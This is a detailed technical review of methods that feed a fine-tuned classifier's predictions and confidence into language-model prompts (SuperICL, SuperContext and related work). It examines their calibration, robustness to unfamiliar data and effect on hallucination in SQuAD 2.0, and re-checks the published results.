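This is evidence that confidence correlates with performance, which is useful but weaker than calibration. For example, a classifier could be right 50% of the time at a confidence of 0.6, 65% at 0.8 and 80% at 0.95. Its accuracy would rise with its confidence, but every confidence would be too high. The main charts also plot normalised performance rather than accuracy on the vertical axis, so readers can't tell from them whether a confidence of 0.9 means 90% accuracy.

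The error rates that Yang and colleagues list suggest that ELECTRA-large was overconfident. It was wrong on about 17% of some 37,700 cases, although most cases had a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0. These figures leave out grammar and sentence similarity, whose scores are probably correlations rather than accuracies. The comparison is rough, and confirming the overconfidence would require the average confidence on the same cases.

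A classifier can also be well calibrated but useless. SQuAD 2.0 has a nearly even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a classifier that gave every question a 50% chance of being unanswerable would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. A developer therefore needs to check both calibration error, which measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, and AUC, which measures how often correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones.

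### When the data come from another source

A classifier is calibrated only for a particular kind of data. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) defines calibration relative to a data distribution, so a classifier may be calibrated for its training distribution but not for the data it is later used on. If the new cases are harder in ways the classifier doesn't detect, its accuracy falls while its confidence stays high.

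Desai and Durrett measured this by training RoBERTa on one dataset and testing it on a related one. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, and "scaled" means that the temperature was fitted on the original dataset.

| Trained on, then tested on | Error on original source, raw / scaled | Error on new source, raw / scaled | Best temperature, original / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: SNLI, then MNLI | 1.93 / 0.84 | 3.62 / 1.46 | 1.16 / 1.25 |
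| Same meaning: Quora questions, then Twitter | 2.33 / 0.88 | 9.55 / 7.86 | 1.39 / 2.79 |
| Sentence completion: SWAG, then HellaSWAG | 1.76 / 0.76 | 11.93 / 11.22 | 1.10 / 2.77 |

Temperature scaling carried over well on the inference task, where the original and new data needed similar temperatures. It hardly helped on HellaSWAG, a dataset built to be difficult for such models, where RoBERTa's accuracy was 42%, down from 82% on the original data. The original data needed a temperature of 1.10 and HellaSWAG needed 2.77, a difference that no one could have predicted from the original calibration set.

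Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the classifier to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. This cut the calibration error on HellaSWAG to 2.14 points but raised it on the original SWAG data to 8.81. Label smoothing would therefore be a poor choice for a developer who expects mostly cases like the training data.

A better solution is to label a small sample from the new source. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that had this problem. Two other standard corrections, fitted on the original data, left an early version with an F1 of only about 0.22 on a new source. For a later version, the developers fitted a temperature and a cut-off for each category on 172 examples from the new source, and F1 on the remaining 348 rose from 0.493 to 0.699. Some of that gain comes from the cut-offs, and F1 measures labels rather than calibration.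 The classifier had also been underconfident on the new text, so lowering every confidence as a precaution would have made the underconfidence worse.

Temperature scaling can't fix a classifier whose confidence no longer distinguishes right from wrong predictions, because with two labels it changes how high the confidences are but not their order. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports this loss of separation in an encoder that finds names in financial text. On familiar data, the encoder's confidence separated its correct predictions from its errors with an AUC of 0.922. The AUC fell to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

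SuperContext relies on the classifier's confidence when inputs differ from the classifier's training data, which is when that confidence is least dependable. A language model given a confidence score of 95% cannot detect this mismatch.

### Asking the language model how sure it is

A developer could instead prompt the language model to rate its own confidence, which requires no classifier or labels. The main drawback is that these ratings are coarse.

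In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine language models on three datasets of questions with two possible answers. They asked each model for a label and a confidence score, then counted how many different scores it used on each dataset. The median was six, and the most common score covered a median of 58% of cases. Because so many cases share a score, a user who wants to act on the least certain 30% might find no cut-off that selects them.

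Other studies also found that language models state only a few distinct confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Each used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up more than 78% of its answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight values on SST-2 and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of its predictions left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Getting above 98% required moving to the next available cut-off, which set aside 39.7%.

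Coarse scores can still be informative. In tests by Sun and colleagues, strong models' stated confidence ranked cases well once it was converted to the probability of "yes" (a "no" at 0.95 becomes 0.05). Encoders' scores are also unevenly spread. In the radiology study, between 80% and 98% of the better encoders' scores were close to 0 or 1.

Asking for more decimal places doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues asked for three, ranking got worse in all six cases they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the ranking score fell from 0.936 to 0.580, below the score expected from random numbers.

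They had more success asking ten questions about each case and combining the answers with a small statistical model, which raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228. However, this took ten calls per case. It also ranked cases better than a single stated confidence in only 4 of 25 comparisons when the questions were separate sub-questions, and 9 of 25 when they were rewordings of the original. The statistical model needs at least 155 labelled examples, which a developer could use to train a classifier instead.

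Another option is to read the probabilities that the language model assigns to its output words, but providers revealed these for only two of the nine models in this study. Word probabilities take many more values than stated confidence, but they aren't necessarily better calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation, found stated confidence better calibrated for every model. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's average calibration error over four datasets was 23.5 points for stated confidence and 28.3 for word probabilities. Both are far above a calibrated encoder's error on familiar data.

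On unfamiliar data, a generative model's confidence may identify errors better than the encoder's. In the financial study, the best confidence score from a generative model had an AUC of 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets, compared with the encoder's 0.633 and 0.615, even though the encoder was the stronger model on familiar text. A developer who expects unfamiliar data should compare how well the two confidence scores identify errors on a few hundred labelled cases from the new source.

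## Putting the classifier's prediction in the prompt

SuperICL and SuperContext both put the classifier's label and confidence in the prompt. SuperICL also includes solved examples with the classifier's results on them, while SuperContext can work without these examples. In the published tests, both methods scored far above the language model alone but only slightly above the classifier alone.

### How SuperICL builds its prompt

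Xu and colleagues first fine-tune RoBERTa-large on the whole training set for a task. They draw 32 examples at random from that set to serve as demonstrations and run the classifier on each one. Each demonstration in the prompt includes the input, the classifier's label, its confidence and the correct label. The new case comes last, in the same layout, with a blank for GPT-3.5 to fill in the label. If GPT-3.5's label differs from the classifier's, they can prompt it again to explain why.

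MRPC tests whether two news sentences mean the same thing. Each demonstration in the MRPC prompt contains two sentences, a line with RoBERTa-large's prediction and its confidence in brackets, and a line with the true label. The prompt doesn't explain the task, so GPT-3.5 has to infer from the demonstrations what the labels mean and how much to rely on the classifier.

The two sentences about the Washington sniper suspects use nearly the same words, but the witness and the defendant have swapped roles. RoBERTa-large predicted "equivalent" with a confidence of 0.82, and GPT-3.5 correctly overrode it with "not equivalent".

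If 0.82 was well calibrated, about four in five such predictions are right, and overriding all of them would do harm. GPT-3.5 therefore needed evidence from the sentences to override one. It wrote its mistaken explanation after choosing the label, so the explanation is weak evidence of how it chose.

Overrides can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In an inference example, one sentence says that nobody would buy the stock without the discount, and the other says that nobody would buy it with a discount. RoBERTa-large correctly labeled the pair a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.6. GPT-3.5 changed the label to "entailment", with the explanation that the two sentences were essentially the same statement.

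### How SuperContext builds its prompt

In the basic version of Yang and colleagues' method, the prompt contains an instruction, the new case, the predicted label and the confidence. For sentiment, ChatGPT's instruction is to label a sentence positive or negative, using the prediction of a fine-tuned model with 334 million parameters as a reference. This prompt has no demonstrations, so it is about a thirtieth as long as one with 16. Yang and colleagues also gave Llama 2, which was worse at following instructions, a version with 16 demonstrations, each with ELECTRA-large's prediction and confidence.

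The prompt can also ask the large language model for its reasons. In the published template, ChatGPT rates how much the classifier influenced it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and names the word or phrase that mattered most before giving its label. SuperICL asks for an explanation after the model has chosen its label.

These prompts were not always worded carefully. The grammar template contains the phrase "sentiment of a sentence's grammar", apparently left over from the sentiment version. If Yang and colleagues used the template as printed, this wording may have affected ChatGPT's grammar scores.

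### SuperICL's results on GLUE

GLUE is a set of language understanding tasks that researchers have used since 2018 to compare models. The scores below are accuracies, except CoLA's, which is a correlation.

| Task | GPT-3.5 with 32 demonstrations | RoBERTa-large | SuperICL | Gain over the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: inference, familiar kinds of text | 80.80 | 88.68 | 89.31 | 0.63 |
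| MNLI: inference, other kinds of text | 82.39 | 89.47 | 89.61 | 0.14 |
| SST-2: sentiment | 91.39 | 96.44 | 96.79 | 0.35 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 80.52 | 94.07 | 94.16 | 0.09 |
| MRPC: same meaning, news sentences | 60.05 | 83.09 | 86.03 | 2.94 |
| QQP: same meaning, questions | 81.64 | 92.11 | 92.14 | 0.03 |
| CoLA: grammar | 60.51 | 64.55 | 64.57 | 0.02 |
| RTE: inference, small dataset | 86.28 | 87.00 | 87.73 | 0.73 |
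| Mean of the eight rows | 77.95 | 86.93 | 87.54 | 0.62 |

Xu and colleagues report averages of 81.32 for the language model, 88.68 for the classifier and 89.90 for the combination, which would be a gain of 1.22 points over the classifier. Those averages don't match the eight scores in the same table. The actual means, in the last row, give about half that gain.

MRPC accounts for 60% of the total gain, and the other seven scores rose by an average of 0.28 points. On QNLI, the task closest to deciding whether a passage contains an answer, the combination added less than 0.1 points. A reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper called the improvements over RoBERTa "relatively minor".

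The MRPC gain may be partly due to a weak classifier. In *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles*, Mojarradi, McCraith and colleagues (2024) used a ready-made RoBERTa-large that alone scored 89.71 on the same 408 pairs, higher than SuperICL scored with its RoBERTa-large in any run.

The scores also depend on which demonstrations the random draw produced. Xu and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with five different draws.

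| Task | GPT-3.5 alone, mean | RoBERTa-large | SuperICL, mean | SuperICL, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.77 | 88.68 | 89.00 | 88.78 to 89.31 |
| SST-2 | 93.28 | 96.44 | 96.61 | 96.56 to 96.79 |
| MRPC | 69.12 | 83.09 | 86.52 | 84.31 to 87.99 |

The headline MNLI score, 89.31, is the highest of the five runs. The mean gain over the classifier is 0.32 points, about half the headline gain. On SST-2, four of the five runs classified only one more sentence correctly than RoBERTa-large, out of 872. I see no sign that anyone chose the headline run to make the method look better, since its MRPC score was below average.

 

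But the same draw gave GPT-3.5 alone its worst scores on both SST-2 and MRPC, so the main table overstates the usual gap between SuperICL and GPT-3.5. On MRPC, the gap was 26 points in the table and 17 on average.

SuperICL was also much more stable than GPT-3.5 alone, whose MRPC accuracy ranged from 60.05 to 73.53 depending on which demonstrations were drawn. Xu and colleagues attribute this stability to the reference prediction. They are surely right, but any system that mostly copies one classifier will be stable. The same reviewer suggested that copying might also explain why the choice of demonstrations mattered so little.

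Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler way to combine the models, averaging GPT-3.5's and RoBERTa-large's probabilities. Accuracy was 73.22 on MNLI, 95.87 on SST-2 and 76.96 on MRPC, each below RoBERTa-large alone. But an equal average gives the weaker model as much weight as the stronger one. They don't report a weighted combination, which would have been a harder test for SuperICL.

The gains were larger when the classifier was tested outside its training language. For the inference test in 15 languages, Xu and colleagues trained XLM-V, a multilingual classifier, only on English. GPT-3.5 averaged 64.94, XLM-V 73.03 and the combination 74.11. The combination beat XLM-V in every language except Urdu, and by five points in German.

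### SuperContext's results on unfamiliar data

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 15 out-of-distribution datasets covering eight tasks. They tested the two language models on different samples of the data, so the classifier has two scores.

| Method | With ChatGPT | With Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 66.67 | 55.92 |
| Language model, 16 random demonstrations | 72.28 | 58.54 |
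| Language model, 16 similar demonstrations | 71.69 | 59.69 |
| Classifier alone (ELECTRA-large) | 79.86 | 76.84 |
| Combined, no demonstrations | 80.05 | 73.89 |
| Combined, 16 demonstrations | not reported | 79.08 |
| Combined, without confidence | 78.43 | 75.68 |
| Combined, with reasons | 78.77 | not tested |

SuperContext's average score was 13.4 points higher than ChatGPT's alone, 7.8 points higher than ChatGPT's with 16 demonstrations, and 0.19 points higher than ELECTRA-large's alone. A developer who already had the classifier would have paid for a ChatGPT call on every case for almost no improvement in the average.

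The average also obscures cases where ChatGPT did better without the classifier. Yang and colleagues trained ELECTRA-large on MRPC's news sentences and tested it on pairs of questions from the website Quora. ChatGPT alone scored 69.94 and ELECTRA-large 54.36. Together they scored 55.06, less than a point above ELECTRA-large alone. On grammar, the combination scored 41.47, above ELECTRA-large but well below the 47.15 that ChatGPT scored with 16 demonstrations and no classifier.

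With Llama 2 and 16 demonstrations, the gain over the classifier was larger, at 2.24 points, but all of it came from one task, judging whether two texts mean the same thing. On that task's datasets, with a classifier trained on MRPC, accuracy rose from 37.59 to 54.63. The task has only two possible answers, so the first score is worse than guessing and the second is not much better than guessing. Across the other seven tasks, the combination was on average slightly worse than ELECTRA-large.

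### Tests with newer language models

SuperICL used a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022, and SuperContext used ChatGPT and Llama 2 models from 2023. These models are now weak baselines. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the ChatGPT model used in SuperContext, was one of only two prompted models that consistently did worse than the encoder on sentiment.

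No one appears to have published a repeat of either method with a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (Beno, 2025), used two OpenAI models from 2024. Beno fine-tuned a base and a large version of ELECTRA on 102,097 film and business reviews, then put their predictions in prompts asking GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to label each review negative, neutral or positive. Beno also instructed the models to answer in one word and not to use "mixed", which addresses the problem of labels outside the list.

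GPT-4o-mini alone had an F1 of 79.41, and ELECTRA-base alone had 79.14. With ELECTRA-base's prediction in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 82.50, more than three points above either model's own score. This is the method's largest gain on ordinary test data, and it came from two models that were about equally good. ELECTRA-large is stronger and scored 82.76 alone. With its prediction in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 83.80 and GPT-4o reached 83.19, gains of 1.0 and 0.4 points over the classifier.

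Even the successful pairing did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone on the second, harder round of DynaSent, a set of business reviews. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.02 alone and 75.33 with ELECTRA-base's predictions, while ELECTRA-base alone scored 70.67. A developer using a current language model could easily have a classifier that is weaker than the model, as here, since GPT-6 Luna beat encoders by about 15 points on emotion datasets the encoders had not trained on.

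Beno also fine-tuned the GPT models on the same reviews, which worked better than any combination. GPT-4o-mini reached 86.51 after $16.60 of training, less than a third of the $53.26 spent training ELECTRA-large. These figures exclude the cost of running the models afterwards. Adding ELECTRA-base's predictions to a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini lowered its F1 from 86.70 to 81.06, and including them during fine-tuning only raised it to 81.84. If the provider allows fine-tuning, it is worth trying before building a combined system.

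*Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) shows that a classifier can still offer useful information to a newer model, although it didn't combine the two. It tested a fine-tuned German BERT and Llama 4 Maverick on identifying sentences about threats or solutions in climate news. BERT had an F1 of 0.83 and Llama 0.78. They disagreed on about a fifth of sentences, and in those cases BERT was right about twice as often as Llama. Unless a language model given BERT's prediction could recognise the third of disagreements where BERT was wrong, it would do best to copy BERT every time.

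### One classifier or several

Mojarradi and colleagues extended SuperICL to use two to five classifiers, and call the method Ensemble SuperICL. Each demonstration lists every classifier's label and confidence before the correct label, and the instruction allows the language model to use these outputs "as an aid". In one of their sentiment examples, a sarcastic remark about the director Sam Mendes, the classifier BART-large predicts positive with 0.93 confidence, while ELECTRA-large predicts negative with 0.88. Examples like this are meant to teach the language model which classifier to trust.

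The language model was Llama 3 8B, and the classifiers were mostly ready-made ones that others had already fine-tuned on each GLUE task.

| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with demonstrations | 94.15 | 75.25 | 71.24 | 55.43 |
| Best classifier alone | 96.56 | 89.95 | 90.39 | 67.43 |
| Llama 3 with one classifier and demonstrations | 96.56 | 89.22 | 87.45 | 67.21 |
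| Majority vote of the classifiers | 96.67 | 90.69 | 91.39 | 65.64 |
| Ensemble SuperICL, best setting | 97.13 | 91.42 | 91.27 | 70.36 |
| Ensemble SuperICL, mean of five draws | 96.90 | 90.39 | 91.27 | 69.51 |

The third row effectively repeats SuperICL, and it never beat the best classifier alone. On MNLI it was about three points worse. This is a poor result for SuperICL, though Llama 3 8B is a small language model and might be worse at using the predictions than GPT-3.5 was.

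Several classifiers did better, but the best settings came out of more than 500 experiments, and Mojarradi and colleagues picked them by their scores on the evaluation data. That favours the method, because some settings will score well by luck. On MRPC, the lead over a majority vote was three pairs out of 408. Averaged over five draws of demonstrations, Ensemble SuperICL was slightly behind the majority vote on MRPC and MNLI and ahead on SST-2 and CoLA. (For MNLI, the repeated runs used the second-best setting, because the best had no demonstrations to vary.)

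The gain is large only on CoLA, at about two points over the best classifier and four over the classifiers' vote. On the other tasks, a developer with several classifiers could get nearly the same accuracy by counting their votes, without a language model.

Weak classifiers sometimes helped more than strong ones. On CoLA, MobileBERT, with 25 million parameters, scored 52.78, Llama 3 with eight demonstrations scored 55.19, and the two together scored 60.33. As with Beno's base model, the classifier and the language model were close in accuracy and evidently made different mistakes.

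### Label alone or label with confidence

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the SuperICL prompt to see which ones mattered.

| What the prompt leaves out | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
| The prediction for the new case | 81.23 | 92.43 | 65.69 |
| All confidence scores | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| The demonstrations | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| Demonstrations and confidence scores | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |
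| For comparison: RoBERTa-large alone | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from including the classifier's prediction for the new case. Without it, accuracy fell almost to that of GPT-3.5 alone. Xu and colleagues note that it stayed a little higher, and suggest that the classifier's predictions on the demonstrations passed on some knowledge of the task. They may be right, but the difference on MRPC was under six points, and GPT-3.5's own accuracy there varied by 13 points between draws.

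Removing confidence scores clearly hurt accuracy on MRPC, where it fell below the lowest of the five runs that included them. On MNLI and SST-2, the loss was about half a point or less. In SuperContext, removing them lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, with most of the loss on MNLI. Ensemble SuperICL lost between 0.3 and 3.1 points on each of its five datasets, though those tests used settings chosen because they worked well with confidence scores included.

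Beno got a different result. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.80 with ELECTRA-large's label alone, 83.27 with the probabilities of all three labels instead, and 83.66 with both. GPT-4o scored 83.19, 82.99 and 83.31 in the same three conditions. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs.

One possible explanation is that older models copied the classifier's label when it came without a confidence score, as ChatGPT apparently did on most tasks. GPT-4o-mini wasn't simply copying, since it beat ELECTRA-base by three points when given only the label. Including a confidence score adds a few tokens to the prompt, and a developer can test on labelled cases whether it helps.

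### Demonstrations or none

For GPT-3.5, demonstrations added 2.4 points on MRPC and less than half a point on MNLI and SST-2. On those two tasks, SuperICL did as well with two or four demonstrations as with 32. In their reply to reviewers, Xu and colleagues say that accuracy on MNLI was much lower with one or two demonstrations, which are too few to show all three labels. They also tried choosing demonstrations similar to the new case and found only a marginal improvement.

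Llama 2 needed demonstrations to use the classifier's predictions properly. Without them, SuperContext scored 45.67 on sentence similarity, even though the prompt included the prediction of ELECTRA-large, which scored 80.74 on its own. With 16 demonstrations, SuperContext also scored 80.74. The two scores matched exactly on QQP as well, so Llama 2 had apparently learned to copy the classifier's predictions.

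On some tasks, Llama 3 did worse with more demonstrations. Given ELECTRA-large's prediction, it scored 88.42 on MNLI without demonstrations and 81.38 with 32. On MRPC, the score fell from 89.95 to 87.01. So 32 is not a safe default, because the right number of demonstrations depends on the language model and the task.

The strongest evidence for including demonstrations comes from a test in which the classifier was usually wrong. Mojarradi and colleagues used Llama 3 to sort 700 medical exam questions into dentistry and surgery. ELECTRA-large, one of the classifiers, had been trained on MNLI but not on this task, and it was right only 29.86% of the time. Without demonstrations, adding its predictions to the prompt lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 70.29% to 57.00%. With eight demonstrations, adding the predictions raised accuracy from 75.29% to 78.57%.

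A classifier that is wrong 70% of the time on two-answer questions is informative, because the opposite of its prediction is usually right. Llama 3 could detect this pattern only from demonstrations that showed the predictions next to the correct labels. Unlike in SuperICL, the classifier, ELECTRA-large, had not been trained on the demonstration questions, so its mistakes on them were typical of its mistakes on new questions.

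A developer can also state facts about the data in the prompt. Xu and colleagues added a line giving the share of each label in the training set. On MRPC, where two-thirds of the pairs are equivalent in both training and test data, accuracy rose from 86.03 to 87.25. On SST-2, where the shares differ, it fell by 0.12 points, and on MNLI it didn't change. Such a line is useful only if the new cases have the same mix of labels as the training data.

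### Asking for reasons

Asking ChatGPT for reasons before its label did not help in general. SuperContext's average fell from 80.05 to 78.77, below ELECTRA-large alone. Most of the loss was on MNLI, where the score fell from 87.24 to 80.73. The clearest exception was QNLI, which rose from 82.91 to 83.81. QNLI tests whether a text answers a question, so asking for reasons might be worth testing for that purpose, but the gain was less than a point on one dataset. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for reasons may overload the model with information.

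When asked which of 16 demonstrations had influenced it, ChatGPT named the second more than 35,000 times and the last only about 5,000 times. This suggests that the order of demonstrations matters, although a model's account of what influenced it may be wrong.

SuperICL avoids the loss of accuracy by asking GPT-3.5 for an explanation only after it has given its label. It also asks only when GPT-3.5 overrides the classifier, which is when a person checking the system is most likely to want an explanation. But the language model can make mistakes in these explanations, as it did with Muhammad and Malvo. A system that shows them to users could therefore produce more unsupported statements than one that only gives labels, even if its labels are more accurate.

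## Questions the text does not answer: the main test of hallucination

SuperContext's experiment on SQuAD 2.0 is the most direct published test of whether this method reduces hallucination. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which about half the questions have no answer in the passage. When its prompt included a classifier's answer, ChatGPT invented fewer answers but also got fewer answerable questions right. The classifier alone would almost certainly have done better on both.

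### How the experiment worked

Yang and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0's development set, which has 5,928 answerable questions and 5,945 unanswerable ones. Many of the unanswerable questions fail to match their passage in only one detail. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions and found that 21 swapped in a different name, number or date and 20 used a word with the opposite meaning. For example, one passage gives the sea-level rise projected in the Third Assessment Report, but the question asks about the fourth. Seven of the 100 were actually answerable, so a flawless system would score about 93% on this half of the test.

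The classifier here was RoBERTa-large, which either marks a span (a stretch of the passage) as the answer or abstains. *RoBERTa* (2019) originally trained one part of the network to find the span and another to predict whether the question can be answered, training both together by adding their losses.

SuperContext's prompt contains the passage, the question and RoBERTa-large's output, labelled a "potential answer". The language model has to reason step by step, extract the shortest span that answers the question, and return it in JSON. If the passage has no answer, the model should return "?".

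The published prompt for this task contains no confidence score, unlike the prompts for sentiment and grammar, so the experiment can't show whether calibrated confidence reduces hallucination. The template also doesn't show what ChatGPT was given when RoBERTa-large found no answer.

### Fewer invented answers, fewer correct ones

An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer. On an unanswerable question, only abstaining counts as right. All figures are percentages.

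| System | Unanswerable questions right | Answerable questions right | All questions right | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 32.35 | 79.35 | 55.82 | 96.97 |
| ChatGPT, 16 demonstrations | 13.22 | 76.25 | 44.69 | 99.49 |
| ChatGPT, similar demonstrations | 24.22 | 74.48 | 49.31 | 94.47 |
| SuperContext with ChatGPT | 54.65 | 60.71 | 57.68 | 85.18 |
| Llama 2 alone | 3.72 | 31.87 | 46.48 | 40.09 |
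| Llama 2, 16 demonstrations | 58.99 | 6.08 | 37.56 | 28.50 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned, single-turn | 39.44 | 55.02 | 47.22 | 97.17 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned, multi-turn | 10.47 | 40.16 | 25.70 | 96.40 |
| SuperContext with Llama 2, 16 demonstrations | 63.65 | 32.12 | 47.91 | 41.73 |

The classifier's answer reduced ChatGPT's invented answers from 677 to 454 per 1,000 unanswerable questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 793 to 607 per 1,000 answerable questions. The overall score rose by less than two points.

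Yang and colleagues emphasise the gain on unanswerable questions and write that SuperContext beat both kinds of demonstrations "in terms of all metrics". But in their table, SuperContext got 61% of answerable questions right, while ChatGPT with demonstrations got 74% to 76%.

### Malformed output accounts for much of the gain

Adding the classifier's answer also made ChatGPT worse at following the output format. The share of outputs that were valid JSON fell from 96.97% to 85.18%.

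It's possible to work out how Yang and colleagues scored these outputs, because they also report accuracy on valid outputs alone. For SuperContext with ChatGPT that was 57.81%, which amounts to 49.2% of all questions. The overall score was 57.68%, so the remaining 8.4 points must have come from malformed outputs. Apparently they counted a malformed output as an abstention, which is right whenever the question is unanswerable. The Llama 2 figures fit this explanation. By the same arithmetic, its malformed outputs scored between 50% and 51%, almost exactly the share of unanswerable questions. (In the two fine-tuned rows, malformed outputs seem to have counted as errors.)

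The table below applies this reading to ChatGPT, per 1,000 questions of each kind.

| Outcome | ChatGPT alone | SuperContext |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: valid abstention | 269 | 378 |
| Unanswerable: malformed output, counted as abstention | 54 | 168 |
| Unanswerable: invented answer | 677 | 454 |
| Answerable: correct answer | 793 | 607 |
| Answerable: malformed output | 6 | 128 |
| Answerable: wrong answer or needless abstention | 201 | 265 |

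About half of the improvement on unanswerable questions comes from extra malformed output. Malformed outputs rose by 114 per 1,000 unanswerable questions and 122 per 1,000 answerable ones, so the increase doesn't reflect any ability to tell the two kinds apart. Some of these outputs may have sensibly explained that the passage had no answer, and others may have given an invented answer in plain prose. The true reduction in hallucination could therefore be half the published figure or less.

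The problem is much worse for Llama 2. SuperContext's 63.65% on unanswerable questions comes almost entirely from malformed output, and Llama 2 returned a valid "?" for only about 4% of those questions.

The two rows for Llama 2 without a classifier or fine-tuning are also inconsistent. The two kinds of question are almost equally common, so the overall score should be close to the average of the two separate scores. It is for ChatGPT, but Llama 2 alone should have scored 17.8 and the table gives 46.48. With 16 demonstrations it should have scored 32.6 and the table gives 37.56. Perhaps the 3.72% for Llama 2 alone on unanswerable questions leaves out malformed outputs that the total includes. About 60% of its outputs were malformed, and an accuracy of 61% on unanswerable questions would produce the reported total. Whatever the cause, the rise from 3.72% to 63.65% is not reliable evidence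 that the method works.

### When the trade is worth making

Whether avoiding 223 invented answers justifies losing 186 correct ones depends on how harmful an invented answer is and how often users ask unanswerable questions. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an invented answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. For simplicity, suppose also that wrong answers to answerable questions score 0 and that the published figures are accurate.

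With equal numbers of each kind of question, SuperContext beats ChatGPT alone when 223c is greater than 186, which means c is above 0.84. If c is above 1.34, a program that never answers beats SuperContext, because the penalty for SuperContext's 454 invented answers is larger than the credit for its 607 correct ones. SuperContext is therefore the best of the three only when c is between 0.84 and 1.34.

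Most real users probably ask fewer unanswerable questions than SQuAD 2.0 contains, which changes the balance considerably.

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Fewer inventions per 1,000 questions | Fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions | SuperContext beats ChatGPT alone if c is above | Never answering beats SuperContext if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 112 | 93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
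| 20% | 45 | 149 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 22 | 168 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 11 | 177 | 15.9 | 25.4 |

If one question in ten is unanswerable, SuperContext is worth using only if an invented answer does at least seven or eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That could be true for questions about drug doses, but a developer handling such questions might reasonably prefer a system that abstains far more often.

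Using a classifier directly lets the developer control this trade-off by adjusting a threshold, which SuperContext's prompt does not have. The classifier estimates the probability p that a question is unanswerable, and the system abstains when p is above the threshold. If p is well calibrated and the system always gets answerable questions right, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c). The system should therefore abstain when p is above 0.5 if c = 1, and when p is above 0.2 if c = 4. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose their thresholds on the development set and got slightly better results than by taking the most probable option. They suggest this may be because the mix of questions differs from that in the training set, where only a third are unanswerable.

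Training a language model to abstain can lower its accuracy even more. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) compared several training methods on questions without a passage. One existing method, R-Tuning, reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on trivia questions from 68.4% to 26.3%, because the model declined so many questions it could have answered. An and Xu's own method kept accuracy at 61.7% and did better on their measure of correct abstention. It samples ten answers to each training question, groups those with the same meaning, and rewards the model for being "sure" only when at least half the samples agree.

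Their evaluation is also a useful template for tests of SuperContext. They compute one F1 score for answering the questions the original model got right and another for abstaining on those it got wrong, then take the harmonic mean, so a system that does badly on either can't get a high score.

### Two baselines the table leaves out

A program that always abstains gets 5,945 of the 11,873 questions right, or 50.07%. Seven of the nine systems in the table score below that, including SuperContext with Llama 2 at 47.91%. The other two, ChatGPT alone and SuperContext with ChatGPT, score 5.8 and 7.6 points above it.

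The other missing baseline is RoBERTa-large by itself. Yang and colleagues report the classifier's own scores for all eight language-understanding tasks but not for the hallucination test. Published scores for RoBERTa models on the same development set are far above SuperContext's.

| System | Unanswerable questions right | Answerable questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 100 | 0 | 50.1 |
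| ChatGPT alone | 32.4 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| SuperContext with ChatGPT | 54.7 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa-base alone | 81.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa-large alone, public version | not reported | not reported | 85.2 |
| RoBERTa-large alone, original paper | not reported | not reported | 86.5 |
| People | not reported | not reported | 86.3 |

The original *RoBERTa* score is 86.5, about the same as the human score that Rajpurkar and colleagues obtained by majority vote. A downloadable version, deepset's *roberta-large for QA*, scores 85.2. The separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions come from Microsoft's *deepset-roberta-base-squad2*, a listing for a smaller model. Even that model scores higher than SuperContext, by 27 points on unanswerable questions and 17 on answerable ones. Compared with ChatGPT alone, it gives only 14 fewer correct answers per 1,000 answerable questions and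 nearly 500 fewer invented answers per 1,000 unanswerable ones.

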